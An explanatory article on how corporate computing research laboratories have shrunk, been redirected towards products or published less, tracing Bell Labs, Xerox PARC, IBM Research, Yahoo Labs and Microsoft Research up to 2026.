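# The decline of corporate research laboratories in computing, from Yahoo Labs to Microsoft Research

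## What is a corporate research laboratory?

A corporate research laboratory is a unit of a company that does research beyond the needs of current products and is managed separately from the product teams. General Electric opened one of the first in the United States in 1900, and other electrical, chemical and photographic companies followed. In computing, the best-known laboratories are Bell Labs, Xerox PARC, IBM Research and Microsoft Research. Their scientists chose many of their own problems and published the results, much as university researchers do. Their work produced much of everyday computing, including the transistor and on-screen windows.

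Since the 1980s, companies have closed some of these laboratories, shrunk others and tied others more closely to products. Yahoo dissolved its laboratory in 2016. Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014, and in 2026 it changed the leadership of Microsoft Research and moved a leading AI group into the division that builds its models. People usually call all of these changes "decline", but a company can make one without the others.

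### Research, product development and embedded research

In *The Age of Industrial Laboratories*, a history of American laboratories, Martin finds that companies usually kept their laboratories strictly separate from production, staffed them with trained scientists and engineers, and shielded them from the pressure of short-term profit. One exception was the electronics company RCA, which kept its researchers close to its factories in the 1950s. This made RCA good at manufacturing transistors, but it lagged in the laboratory work that produced new semiconductor materials.

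The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Definitions of Research and Development* collects the official U.S. definitions, which divide research and development into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view, applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products. Software work counts as research and development only if it involves real uncertainty and aims to close a gap in knowledge. Debugging, adding functions to an existing program and writing new software by known methods don't qualify.

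Corporate laboratories do applied research as well as basic research. The chemist Wallace Carothers joined DuPont on a promise that he would not have to do practical work, and his curiosity about how long-chain molecules form led to nylon within a decade. Martin argues that the line between pure and applied work quickly stopped making sense inside an industrial laboratory. The definition above is therefore based on how a company manages its research, whether basic or applied.

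The main alternative is embedded research, in which scientists work in product teams and report to product managers. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) describes a company that relied heavily on this model, although it also had a research group. A single team would typically explore an idea, write production or near-production code from the first day, and then help to run the service. MapReduce, Google's method for spreading a computation over very many machines, came from an engineering team that needed it. This arrangement nearly eliminates the handover from laboratory to product, and it gives researchers real users to test ideas on. Spector and colleagues, who worked at Google, acknowledged that people close to a product risk getting drawn into daily business and missing new developments, and that their work tends to be incremental. Google's researchers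 still published under this model, and the company's output rose from 13 papers in 2003 to 279 in 2011.

*The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, by Arora, Belenzon and Rios, found that centralised research and development was more scientific and broader in scope than the decentralised kind. Decentralised companies invested less in research, yet their sales grew faster and the stock market valued them more highly. These are correlations, and may only reflect that fast-growing companies organise themselves differently. Still, the figures would not persuade an executive that a central laboratory is clearly worth the money.

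A company can also pay a university to do research. The professor remains the university's employee, trains students on the project and needs publications to win tenure. *A Perspective on Computing Research Management* (Levin, 2007) explains that Microsoft Research used grants and fellowships this way for topics it thought worthwhile but did not staff itself. This arrangement does not give the company an in-house colleague who knows both the science and the company's own systems.

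### How academic-style publishing works

Academic-style publishing means releasing methods and evidence by default, in journals, at peer-reviewed conferences or as preprints, which are papers released before or without peer review. This is a stricter standard than publishing technical reports, in which a company describes its own system in as much or as little detail as it likes. It is also stricter than releasing open weights, the parameters of a trained AI model that others can then run, because a company can do so without disclosing the data or the training method.

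Levin, who directed Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory and believed in the practice, describes it in unusually concrete terms. The laboratory then had about 40 researchers, no fixed groups and no layer of management between the researchers and the director's office. Researchers chose their own problems, and a project went ahead only if it attracted enough colleagues. Management limited the range of problems earlier, by choosing which fields to hire in. In a typical year the laboratory received over 100 applications, interviewed 20 to 25 people and made four to six offers, all in fields related to distributed computing.

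Companies differed widely in how they approved papers. Some laboratories counted publications when they assessed their staff, while others discouraged them, sometimes just by putting every paper through a long legal review. Microsoft's lawyers dealt mainly with patents. They worked with researchers to file an application on the central invention, and a patent allowed the company to publish the paper and still control the use of the technology. Outside referees for conferences and journals judged the science. In computer science, a leading conference often carries as much prestige as a journal. Outside review also suited Microsoft's managers, who could assess the laboratory's work by whether the top conferences accepted its papers over several years.

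Papers reach readers months or years after the results, so a laboratory that only read the literature would always be behind. Levin's answer was to bring in people from universities. More than 250 graduate students came to Microsoft's American laboratories as interns each year, at a time when Microsoft Research employed just over 750 researchers worldwide. They brought news of unpublished work at their universities and took ideas back. Professors came for a week or two as consultants or for a full sabbatical year, and these stays nearly always led to joint papers. Computing conferences also depend on volunteers to referee submissions and choose the programme. A company that gives its scientists time for this work helps the whole field, and in return its scientists help to set the field's standards.

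Levin called this perhaps the most "university-like" of the corporate models, and did not claim that it would suit every company.

### What a company gives away and what it gets back

Publication creates spillovers, which are benefits from a company's research that go to others who did not pay for it, including rivals. For *History of Physicists in Industry*, Anderson and Butler (2008) interviewed physicists and research managers at 15 American companies. A Bell Labs physicist recalled a 1995 meeting at which a vice-president of AT&T, the telephone company that owned Bell Labs, described the problem using the example of bandwidth. While AT&T was a monopoly, an engineer who found a way to double the number of calls on a wire saved the company the cost of more wires and poles. Once AT&T had competitors, they used the same invention, capacity outgrew demand, and prices collapsed. By this reasoning,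 every technical advance that Bell Labs published was "against the interest of AT&T". This is one person's memory of an argument by an executive who wanted to cut costs, so it shouldn't settle the matter, but it shows how publishing research can lose a company money once it has competitors, even if it did no harm when the company was a monopoly.

Doing research also helps a company understand and use research done elsewhere, an ability called absorptive capacity. The quantum theory behind the transistor came largely from European universities, and anybody could read the papers. But Bell Labs had built up expertise in the theory at a time when, according to Martin, most American universities still lacked a quantum theorist. When semiconductors began to look useful, its researchers could see what the theory implied for an amplifier, and they invented the transistor there in 1947. Spector and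 colleagues give a defensive version of this point, listing the wish not to be blindsided by new technology among the reasons technology companies pay for research.

### Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and IBM Research

Technology executives and investors still invoke these three when they announce new laboratories, Quartz has reported. Each depended on a parent company with an unusually strong hold on its market.

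AT&T set up Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, in 1925. AT&T had a monopoly of most American telephone service, and the local companies in its system paid it a licence fee that helped to support research, so telephone subscribers bore much of the cost. Former researchers told the National Research Council that steady funding was one reason for the laboratory's success, since the budget did not grow much in good times or shrink much in bad ones (*Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research*, 2006). Martin adds that basic research also helped to hold off government regulators. But the National Research Council pointed out that the Bell System, with little pressure to improve its services, adopted some of the laboratory's inventions slowly or never.

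The Unix operating system shows how an idea could spread beyond the laboratory that produced it. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began developing Unix at Bell Labs in 1969 and described it in a journal article in 1974. AT&T, which a 1956 antitrust settlement kept out of the computer business, licensed the code cheaply to universities. Programmers at Berkeley extended it, and Sun Microsystems, founded in 1982, built a large workstation business on their version. AT&T tried to market Unix once the law allowed, then sold its Unix subsidiary to the software company Novell in 1993.

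In 1984 the government's antitrust case broke up the Bell System. AT&T kept Bell Labs but lost the local companies and their licence fees. One manager told Anderson and Butler that about 80% of the laboratory's research in the 1990s had nothing to do with AT&T's business. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment maker, Lucent, and most of Bell Labs went with it. The physicists were pleased at first, because Lucent manufactured devices. But Lucent set the research budget as a percentage of revenue, so the laboratory shrank when the company did. Nokia owns Bell Labs today.

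**Xerox PARC.** Xerox founded its Palo Alto Research Center in 1970 to prepare for a future of digital documents, and funded it from its copier business. A Xerox manager suggested to Anderson and Butler that PARC may have been viable partly because the company was close to a monopoly at the time. During the 1970s PARC's researchers built a personal computer with a graphical interface, in which the user pointed at windows and menus with a mouse instead of typing commands. Apple's engineers saw the work in 1979. Xerox began selling a computer of this kind in 1981, but it was expensive and few people bought it. Apple brought the idea to a mass market with the Macintosh in 1984, and Microsoft followed with Windows.

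Why Xerox missed its chance is still disputed. John Seely Brown, a former director of PARC, and Paul Duguid argue that know-how moves more easily between people who do the same work at different companies than between scientists and engineers at the same company. This would explain why the interface failed to spread within Xerox but reached Apple. In *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs*, Singer and Malkhi relate another version, in which the researchers would not make practical compromises and the managers failed to bridge the gap. Xerox's failure to see the value of PARC's work can also be overstated, since the laser printer, another PARC invention, became a big business for the company.

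Bob Taylor, who ran PARC's computer science laboratory, left in the early 1980s to found a laboratory for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and about a dozen researchers followed him. Levin worked for Taylor at both laboratories and took Taylor's management principles to Microsoft in 2001. Xerox turned PARC into a subsidiary in 2002 and donated it to the nonprofit institute SRI International in 2023.

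**IBM Research.** IBM opened its first laboratory at Columbia University in 1945, added one in Zurich about a decade later and moved its research headquarters to Yorktown Heights, New York, in 1961. Its dominance of the computer market in the 1960s and 1970s paid for this expansion. Researchers at the small Zurich laboratory won the Nobel Prize in Physics in both 1986 and 1987, a success that an IBM executive, according to Martin, attributed to "poor management". Researchers at the outlying sites often felt that nobody was watching them closely.

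The relational database was IBM's major contribution to software. In 1970 Edgar Codd, a researcher at its San Jose laboratory, published a paper proposing that databases store information in simple tables, which users could query without knowing how the machine had arranged the data. IBM already sold an older kind of database and was slow to turn Codd's idea into a product. A start-up later renamed Oracle worked from papers by Codd and his colleagues and began selling a relational database in 1979, two years before IBM did. Both companies went on to earn a great deal of money from relational databases.

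In the early 1990s IBM came close to collapse, and some of its leaders questioned the purpose of scientific research. IBM Research survived, but one manager told Anderson and Butler that every researcher now needed a "story" about how the work might some day matter to the company. The link could be remote (quantum computing was accepted), but some people could not come up with one. Recruiters, who had previously hired the best person they could find, also began to ask what a candidate might do for IBM. The laboratory still operates and publishes.

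### Three things that "decline" can mean

A company can do less research, direct its research more closely towards products, or publish less of what its researchers find. For example, a software company might have 100 researchers who choose their own problems and publish 100 papers a year. If it dismissed 50 of them, it would do half as much research, but the remaining researchers could still choose their problems and publish freely. If it instead kept all 100 but had them work on problems set by the managers of its search engine, they would do as much research and publish as many papers as before, but their work would be directed more closely towards a product. If it let all 100 choose their own problems but required a senior executive to approve each paper, and only 50 papers a year were approved, the research would stay the same but outsiders would see half of it.

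The number of papers would fall from 100 to 50 after either the dismissals or the approval rule, so an outsider could not tell from that count which had happened. The outsider could identify the dismissals from the number of staff. Neither count would show the move to search-engine problems. To detect that, the outsider would have to look at what the papers are about and who decides what the researchers do.

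General Electric was a nearly pure case of redirection in the 1980s. Its central laboratory had received 75 to 80% of its money from a levy on the company's businesses, with few conditions. From 1986, researchers had to persuade the businesses to fund each project. GE was highly profitable, and Anderson and Butler describe the change as a shift in the source of the money rather than a cut. One researcher remembered that his first manager had worked there for thirty years without visiting a GE business, whereas people went twice a week under the new system.

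## What happened to Yahoo Labs?

In February 2016 Yahoo moved researchers from its laboratory into its product teams and dropped the name Yahoo Labs. It kept a smaller independent team that went on publishing, though several news outlets reported the change as a closure. The laboratory had already lost many of its people in 2012 and again from 2014.

### A laboratory built on open publication

Yahoo hired Prabhakar Raghavan to run its research group in July 2005, when the company was competing with Google in web search. Raghavan had worked at IBM for 14 years, had written a well-known textbook on randomised algorithms, and edited one of the leading journals in computer science. The group had sites in Berkeley, Pasadena and Sunnyvale, California. When Yahoo (2005) announced the appointment, it said the group's purpose included building "the technical and scientific foundation" for its services.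 After talking with Raghavan, Farber (2005), in *Yahoo's new search master*, was convinced that Yahoo seriously hoped for Nobel prizes.

Yahoo had about 30 researchers at that point. In *Prabhakar Raghavan, Research Chief, Yahoo*, an interview given soon after joining, Raghavan named three fields in which the company would invest: search, social media, and computing systems spread over as many as a million machines. The work on social media would include its economics, such as how to divide the earnings from a video that one person makes and others label. All three fields had obvious uses at Yahoo, but Raghavan also promised scientists that they could publish. The people Yahoo wanted to hire did not want to be told later to give up academic work for products, and many had told Raghavan that this freedom was a large part of the attraction. Raghavan also wanted more patents and called them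 a strategic goal.

The group grew quickly. In January 2006, Yahoo opened its first research sites outside the United States, in Barcelona and Santiago (Charny, 2006, *Yahoo Opens Labs Overseas*). Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an expert on web search, led both. A laboratory in Haifa, Israel, followed in 2008 (Lev-Ram, 2008, *Yahoo joins Google and Microsoft in Israel*). That same year, Yahoo merged the research group with a second unit that worked on the science of search and advertising to form Yahoo Labs. It grew to about 200 employees.

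John Langford, a machine learning researcher, joined Yahoo's New York office in 2006 from a research institute in Chicago. In *John Langford –> Yahoo Research, NY*, he gave four reasons for the move. Yahoo faced many hard learning problems, where basic research had the best chance of making a difference. Its research group understood publishing and conferences. The group was growing, so a new arrival could help to shape it. And the company understood the internet, and was even experimenting with research blogs. He added that Yahoo had "made a strong bet on Yahoo Research", and that the researchers hoped it would pay off.

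These researchers always had ties to the company's products. Raghavan said in the 2005 interview that Yahoo's engineering units did research as well. When the sociologist Duncan Watts joined, *Yahoo Research Expands Team Into Social Sciences* described the group as "integrated with" the business units and product teams. Raghavan had recruited Langford on the premise that Yahoo Research was an experiment in combining very good scientists with close involvement in the company. Langford and other researchers spent less than half their time advising engineers, designing systems and building prototypes. Langford found that this work sharpened the research questions enough to more than justify the time it took.

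Yahoo Labs released Vowpal Wabbit, Langford's open-source program for machine learning on very large data sets. Yahoo bought the blogging service Tumblr in 2013, and within a year its researchers had written a statistical overview of the site and compared it with others. Price (2014) shared this work with librarians in *New Research Paper*. Other researchers at the laboratory analysed political opinions in Twitter messages. Shortly before the reorganisation of 2016, the laboratory also gave academics free use of a very large data set for machine learning. The laboratory was highly regarded by academic measures. In 2012 its researchers helped choose the papers for ICML and KDD, leading conferences on machine learning and data mining.

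### The losses of 2012

Scott Thompson became Yahoo's chief executive at the start of 2012, and by early March Raghavan was leaving, reportedly for Google. Research Live's *Yahoo Labs boss bound for Google ahead of cuts* (2012) reported that people already expected cuts to the research team. The chief technology officer took charge of the laboratory.

On 4 April 2012 Yahoo announced that it was laying off 2,000 of its 14,100 employees. These were the largest layoffs in its 17-year history, according to Liedtke's *New Yahoo CEO sweeps out 2,000 employees in purge* (2012). eWeek's *Yahoo Rebuilding Research Division After 2012's Job Slash* later reported that most of the jobs cut were in products, marketing, research and the international units.

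The laboratory also lost people whom Yahoo had not dismissed. Raghavan's departure and the new chief executive's apparent lack of interest in research caused a crisis of confidence. Several researchers took good offers they already had, and nearly everyone else began looking for work elsewhere. Langford and his New York colleagues kept their jobs but explored so many alternatives that their search made the news. They were in a strong position because companies, governments and universities all wanted people who knew machine learning. A decade earlier, when AT&T cut its research staff, the members of its well-known machine-learning group had needed many months to find new jobs.

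Microsoft moved fastest, opening a laboratory in New York on 3 May, a month after the layoffs, with Langford, Watts and the economist and computer scientist David Pennock as founding members. The New York Times called it "essentially a transplanted team from Yahoo" in an article that MacSurfer carried as *Microsoft Taps Yahoo Scientists for New York Research Lab*. The differing reports of its size can be reconciled. Chayes, who directed the new laboratory, counted 15 researchers, most of them from Yahoo, in *Start Spreading the News … Announcing Microsoft Research New York City!* The blog Computational Complexity put the number from Yahoo at 13. Xconomy's *Microsoft Adds NYC Research Site Targeting Social Science Questions* reported that Microsoft expected 15 researchers but had confirmed only eight on opening day.

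The group continued its Yahoo work on machine learning, the economics of online markets, and social science that uses experiments and data from the web. Langford again gave four reasons for the choice, this time to Knies in *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*: Microsoft had decided quickly; it had become more open, and in particular would support Vowpal Wabbit; it had a tradition of basic research; and it offered collaborations that could lead to both products and research. Two of these, respect for basic research and access to a large company's practical problems, closely resemble the reasons for joining Yahoo six years before. Yahoo's loss was mostly not a loss to the public, because the same people kept working on the same questions at another company that let them publish.

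On the day of the announcement, the blog Computational Complexity was pleased for the researchers but mourned "yet another company abandoning basic research in computer science". One of the departing Yahoo researchers replied in the comments that this was not yet clear. The Barcelona group was largely intact and had just had seven papers accepted at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, and other groups remained. Another reader argued that companies were giving up separate research units rather than research. An anonymous commenter answered that research without a separate unit becomes "a glorified form of development", done by people whose doctorates mainly help with recruiting. The same disagreement arose again in 2016.

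### Rebuilding, then shrinking again

Marissa Mayer, who came from Google, took over as chief executive later in 2012 and set out to rebuild the lab. "The lab is still here – it's been reduced in size," Mayer told Bloomberg in 2013, in a story that cpjobs carried as *Yahoo to rebuild research unit with 50 PhD hires*. By then, Yahoo Labs had hired 30 researchers with doctorates that year and planned to hire 20 more by December. The lab's head, Ron Brachman, had led AI research at AT&T's laboratories and had helped build Yahoo's group since 2005.

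Yahoo spent about $886 million on product development in 2012, 27% less than in 2008. That was still 18% of its sales, compared with 14% at Google and 27% at Facebook. These figures include ordinary engineering, so they don't show what the laboratory cost.

The recovery lasted about two years. Mayer restructured the laboratory in late 2014. By February 2016 its staff was nearly 30% smaller than in mid-2014, and Yahoo had shut at least five of its overseas sites, according to Business Insider figures repeated in IBTimes UK's *Yahoo Research*. Barcelona, which had come through 2012 well, closed in early 2015. Baeza-Yates later said that Yahoo wanted fewer offices in Europe, and Spain was the only country where it had two. If that is right, the group's scientific record had little to do with the decision. *Yahoo shutting down China office in latest cost-cutting move* (2015) reported that Yahoo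 also announced in March 2015 that it would close its research and development centre in Beijing, while Mayer was trying to placate shareholders who wanted lower costs.

### Was 2016 a closure?

On 2 February 2016, Yahoo reported a loss of $4.43 billion for the last quarter of 2015, compared with a profit of $166 million a year earlier. Most of the loss came from items that Yahoo excludes from its adjusted earnings, which were 13 cents a share. Revenue, after fees paid to partner websites, had fallen by 15% in a year, from $1.18 billion to $1.00 billion, and the share price had fallen by 35% in twelve months. Fortune's *Yahoo Plans Major Job Cuts, Seeks ‘Strategic Alternatives’* (2016), a Reuters report, adds that the company would cut about 15% of its staff, close offices in five places and explore "strategic alternatives", which in practice included a sale.

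Two weeks later, Yoelle Maarek, a vice-president of research, announced that Yahoo would "integrate research teams directly into our product teams". It would also keep an independent team, led by Maarek, which would work alone or with product groups. Ben Shahshahani, who ran advertising science, would help to lead the researchers in the product teams. Both groups together would use the name Yahoo Research. Brachman and Baeza-Yates were leaving the company.

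Journalists described the change differently. Business Insider wrote that Yahoo would "pull the plug" on the laboratory. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Yahoo Folds Its Research Unit Into The Rest Of Its Internet Business*, wrote that Yahoo had "axed" it, but also described the independent team that would remain. IBTimes UK called it a restructuring. It is also unclear how many people moved. VentureBeat, which quoted Maarek's post at length, wrote that "some" researchers would work more closely with product staff. Baeza-Yates wrote that all of them moved into product teams, except a smaller unit in Haifa and New York. Neither gave a number.

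The fullest insider explanation is a short answer in *What Went Wrong With Yahoo Labs?*, which Baeza-Yates wrote after leaving. It begins, "Nothing went wrong with Yahoo Labs." Baeza-Yates thought it had been the best applied web research laboratory in the world around 2010, and that after the losses of 2012 it had recovered well and even increased its effect on the business. He wrote that the reorganisation was "surely" unrelated to the laboratory's performance. He attributed it to falling revenue and board pressure on the chief executive, Mayer, who needed drastic measures that would at least look like meaningful change. He added that the researchers "were already working in an embedded fashion".

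This is partly self-defence, since Baeza-Yates had been one of the laboratory's leaders. Baeza-Yates also admitted not really knowing why the reorganisation happened, and offered the part about the board as a personal interpretation. Yahoo's finances that month support that interpretation, since a company with falling revenue, impatient shareholders and a possible sale ahead would look for savings everywhere, but they don't show that the laboratory was performing well. IBTimes UK wrote that Yahoo Labs "did not give desired results", but offered no evidence either. Outsiders could count the laboratory's papers and prizes, but only Yahoo could have measured what its research earned, and well-informed employees might have disagreed about the answer.

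The claim that researchers were already working closely with products is better supported. *Yahoo Research Expands Team Into Social Sciences* described the laboratory this way when Watts joined, and so did Langford in 2012, after the layoffs. This casts doubt on VentureBeat's suggestion that Yahoo had found that isolating researchers from product staff was not the best approach, because Yahoo had not isolated them.

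If the daily work was already so close to products, the reorganisation may at first have changed little for some people except who managed them. A researcher who advises the advertising team but reports to a head of research can turn down a request, or spend half the year on a question that no product needs yet, and the head of research will judge whether that was reasonable. Once the researcher reports to the manager of the advertising team, that manager decides, and has advertising targets to meet. Yahoo therefore did close the laboratory, in the sense of a research unit with its own management, for the people who moved, but not for Maarek's team.

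Most of the known reduction in research came before February 2016. Yahoo Labs lost researchers through the layoffs and departures of 2012 and the site closures of 2014 and 2015, whereas Maarek's announcement in February 2016 mainly moved those who remained. The laboratory may also have lost staff in the company's general job cuts that month.

### Yahoo Research after 2016

The American telephone company Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017 and merged it with AOL. The research group survived the sale. The Algemeiner's *Yahoo to Expand Its R&D Centers in Israel* (2022) described the Haifa centre as staffed by researchers with advanced degrees in computer science, while the larger business in Tel Aviv worked on advertising technology, video and data products.

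The group also continued to publish. Yahoo Research's *Publications* lists 30 items from November 2021 to June 2024, including 11 from 2023. Nearly all are papers, and they appeared at some of the most selective machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. Judging by their titles, ten are about advertising, two about email and one about sorting products in online shops. One advertising paper describes Mystique, a system for pacing an advertiser's budget so it does not run out too early.

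Most of the other 17 are on general problems. One example, a 2023 ICML paper with nothing specific to Yahoo in it, is about logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether somebody will click on a link. Computers often fit such a model by gradient descent, which adjusts it in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error. The paper shows that when a simple boundary separates every yes from every no in the data, gradient descent converges linearly, meaning the remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each step.

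Product work and general work can also inform each other. A 2023 paper on ad targeting uses extreme multi-label classification, which means picking the few labels that fit from an enormous set. Two other papers on the list, from 2022 and 2024, study multi-label methods in general. So Yahoo continued academic-style publishing after it put researchers into product teams. The list can't show whether Yahoo published less than before, because it has no comparable count for the years around 2010, when the laboratory was much admired.

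More recently, Yahoo has used the word "research" for a unit that makes products. In July 2025 it acquired the team behind Cymbal, a start-up that used AI to explain blockchain records in plain language, and put its co-founder Eric Feng in charge of a new research group. His task was to develop "intuitive, intelligent, and forward-looking products", according to The Letter Two's *Yahoo Acquires Team Behind Blockchain Tech Startup Cymbal* (2025). In January 2026 the group, now called Yahoo Research Group, launched Yahoo Scout, which answers questions in ordinary language using web pages and Yahoo's own data. Twenty years after Raghavan named search first among the sciences in which Yahoo would invest, Scout gets information from the web through Microsoft's Bing. Its main AI model is Anthropic's Claude, as Yahoo (2026) stated at the launch.

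It is unclear how Feng's group relates to the older Yahoo Research. In late 2025 Yahoo still had a web page for Yahoo Research. The page listed bringing new algorithms to Yahoo's products first among the group's aims and contributing to its scientific fields last. Yahoo's job advertisement *Senior Research Scientist*, which was online in May 2026, included both aims. The person hired would plan research for Yahoo Mail and align it with "broader business objectives", and would also be expected to publish papers and speak at conferences.

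## How has Microsoft Research changed?

Microsoft Research still has laboratories in Asia, Europe and North America, and its scientists still publish. But Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014, and in 2016 it set up a much larger group for AI products under the executive who also ran research. In 2026 it put its head of information security in charge of Microsoft Research. It also moved AI Frontiers, a leading laboratory there, into Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's models. John Langford, who helped found AI Frontiers, left the company and wrote that the laboratory was over, though Microsoft says its work continues.

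### The mission in 1991 and in 2026

Nathan Myhrvold, who ran Microsoft's advanced technology work, proposed a research laboratory in 1990, when most government and industry research budgets were shrinking. Early the next year he set out the idea for Bill Gates in a 21-page plan, available in Xconomy's *The Memo That Spawned Microsoft Research*. Most corporate laboratories were away from their company's main site, but Microsoft put its researchers on its main campus in Redmond to help their inventions reach products. According to a later Microsoft timeline, the company declared in 1991 that it would support research "without regard to product cycles".

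Rick Rashid came to run the laboratory from Carnegie Mellon University, where he and his students had built Mach, the core of an operating system. They built it without a company's backing, and it became a basis for Apple's Mac OS and iOS. Rashid wanted to recreate that kind of research inside Microsoft, and he wrote a mission statement soon after arriving. In a November 2013 talk, which Knies described in *Rashid on the Value of Research*, Rashid listed the mission's three aims: to "extend the state of the art" in the laboratory's fields, to "contribute technologies to Microsoft products", and to "ensure that Microsoft has a future". He said Microsoft Research still used the statement.

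Rashid had explained these aims two years earlier, at a 20th anniversary event that Knies covered in *20th Anniversary Gets a Fitting Finale*. He stressed that the first aim did not mention Microsoft, and that it did not matter which part of the state of the art the researchers advanced. By that standard, researchers were doing their job even if they proved a theorem of no use to the company. But Rashid also wanted the best ideas in products "as rapidly as we possibly can". Knies wrote that the mission had not changed in two decades. These recollections date from 2011 and 2013, so they are better evidence of how Microsoft Research saw itself then than of the mission's exact wording in 1991.

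Microsoft Research now summarizes its purpose in the title of a page it revised in March 2026, *We advance science and technology to benefit humanity*. The same line was on its home page in August. The line mentions neither Microsoft's products nor the company's future, but the text beneath it keeps most of the older aims: researchers should advance the state of the art, improve the company's existing products and "clear paths to new businesses". The home page also includes the phrase "new foundations for others to build upon", which is close to how the company's timeline describes the lab's purpose in 1991.

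Microsoft Research has a new motto, but these pages don't show that it rewrote its mission. If anything, the motto sounds less commercial than Rashid's version. The page still quotes the previous head of research as president, so the new head doesn't appear to have introduced the motto as part of a turn towards products. The important changes have been in what the lab does.

### The closure of the Silicon Valley laboratory

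Microsoft Research grew from one laboratory in 1991 to 13 facilities in 2013. Microsoft's *20 Years of Inventing the Future* put its staff at about 1,000 computer scientists in 2011. Rashid claimed in his 2013 talk that every Microsoft product contained something from the laboratories. His examples included a tool that proves properties of device drivers, the computer vision in the Kinect games camera, and Flash Fill, which completes a spreadsheet column by working out the pattern from a few entries. Researchers were already contributing to products when Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014.

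In July 2014 Nadella announced a plan to refocus Microsoft on mobile devices and cloud computing, make its culture more nimble, and cut 18,000 jobs. In September the company closed its Silicon Valley laboratory, which Levin had directed. *Microsoft Closes SVC* (Lipton, 2014) put the loss there at about 50 jobs. It quotes the computer scientist Luca Trevisan, who was shocked that Microsoft had dismissed almost all the scientific staff "literally from one day to the next".

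After academics protested, Harry Shum, Microsoft's executive in charge of technology and research, replied in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*. He wrote that every part of the company had to take a share of the job cuts. Microsoft Research still had more than 1,000 people, and Shum described it as one of very few organisations in industry doing "true academic-style open research". He assured academics that its commitment to fundamental research had not changed.

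In his letter, Shum explained why Microsoft Research lost jobs, but not why it closed this laboratory instead of making smaller cuts at all of them. The fifty jobs were less than 5% of the research staff, while the company as a whole cut about 14%. Microsoft Research may have cut jobs elsewhere too, but on these figures the closure reduced the amount of research only slightly. It did not by itself direct the remaining scientists towards products or stop them publishing.

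Lipton, a computer scientist who had watched several laboratories open and close, was less surprised than Trevisan. He thought a company's support for speculative research depends closely on its cash flow. Microsoft had nearly monopolized operating systems for personal computers, but it faced many competitors on mobile devices. He added that researchers need defenders even when money is plentiful. At Bell Labs, Ron Graham had to argue with upper management every year to keep the mathematician Lin, who spent years on a puzzle about the limits of what very small programs can do. In 1970 Lin and Brian Kernighan found a way to divide up networks, and engineers later used it to design chips. According to one of Lipton's friends, nobody senior at Microsoft could still protect investments that would take ten years to mature.

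The cash-flow explanation needs qualifying, because Microsoft could obviously afford 50 researchers. It had just agreed to pay $2.5 billion for the maker of the game Minecraft. Its executives had probably become less willing to pay for the laboratory while they were cutting jobs everywhere else. Lipton did not think the closure reflected badly on the researchers, and noted that the laboratory had produced highly profitable work.

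### Research inside a larger AI organisation

Two years later, Microsoft formed the AI and Research Group under Shum. The group had more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers, focused on the company's AI products, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft Creates AI and Research Group* (2016). That was several times the staff of Microsoft Research, which Shum also led. Microsoft kept its laboratories and made one executive responsible for both research and a large amount of product work, whereas Yahoo broke up its laboratories that year and sent the scientists to product managers.

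Experienced scientists continued to lead Microsoft's research after Shum left in February 2020. The chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, took over Shum's duties. GeekWire reported that Peter Lee, who had spent 22 years at Carnegie Mellon before joining Microsoft in 2010, would become head of Microsoft Research while continuing to run the company's healthcare work. He would now also oversee teams that tried to build new businesses out of research. Eric Horvitz, who had directed the laboratories, became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer.

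In a December 2025 interview, Lee said that a successful disruption from within "actually harms our business", but that if a competitor produced it instead, people would blame Microsoft's researchers for missing it (Albergotti, 2025). For example, if the researchers built an assistant that made a profitable office program unnecessary, Microsoft would lose sales by releasing it, but could lose more if another company released one first. A head of research has to persuade the company to accept the certain loss now. Albergotti saw an example in quantum computing, where Microsoft had reached the final stage of a U.S. defence agency's programme for testing whether different designs can work at a useful scale. If one did, Nadella might have to bet the company's future on the laboratory's work.

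### New leadership in 2026

In March 2026 Igor Tsyganskiy became executive vice-president in charge of Microsoft Research. GeekWire reported that he would also remain the company's global chief information security officer, a post he had held since 2023. Lee became president of Microsoft Science, which covers the physical, biological and medical sciences. He said the change would let him spend less time on management and more on technical work, beginning with AI simulations of patients and laboratories.

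Tsyganskiy wrote at the time that the commitment to foundational research was essential to Microsoft's success. He wanted to continue "driving breakthrough research" and to turn the results into "real-world impact". Rashid gave much the same aims, and new heads of research nearly always say something similar. Tsyganskiy's decisions about staff and computing power will be better evidence of his aims. He also runs Microsoft's security, which may limit his time for research, though a deputy could do much of the daily work.

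Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee announced around the end of September that he was leaving Microsoft. He planned to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI, probably on a one-year contract with an option for a second. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, described his departure as one of several that year while Nadella was reorienting the company towards AI for businesses and the cloud. The executives in charge of gaming and of Windows and devices had retired, and the chief communications officer was leaving.

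Lee told Herrera that he had always wanted to be a racer and had raced karts when young. Microsoft lost someone with 16 years' experience in its laboratories, but he gave no sign that he left because he disagreed with their direction.

### Why Langford wanted larger teams

AI Frontiers began in October 2023 (Microsoft Research, 2024). Langford, who had come to Microsoft's New York laboratory from Yahoo in 2012, created it with several colleagues. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) explains that he had concluded, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that AI research needed more organisation than was usual at Microsoft Research.

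The problem was partly speed, since other companies' groups put so many people and so much support behind an idea that a researcher working alone would probably finish after them. The lone researcher's results would also be unconvincing, because one person could not build strong enough baselines, the existing methods that a new training method is compared with. Improving a small, badly tuned model proves little, since the same trick may do nothing for a well-tuned one.

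AI Frontiers therefore organised its roughly 50 people into larger, coherent projects. It was more organised than Levin's laboratory, but it was not run from the top down. Langford places it "somewhere in the messy middle", and admits that disagreements were sometimes hard to resolve. The researchers had less individual freedom, but they chose this themselves, for scientific reasons rather than to direct their work towards products.

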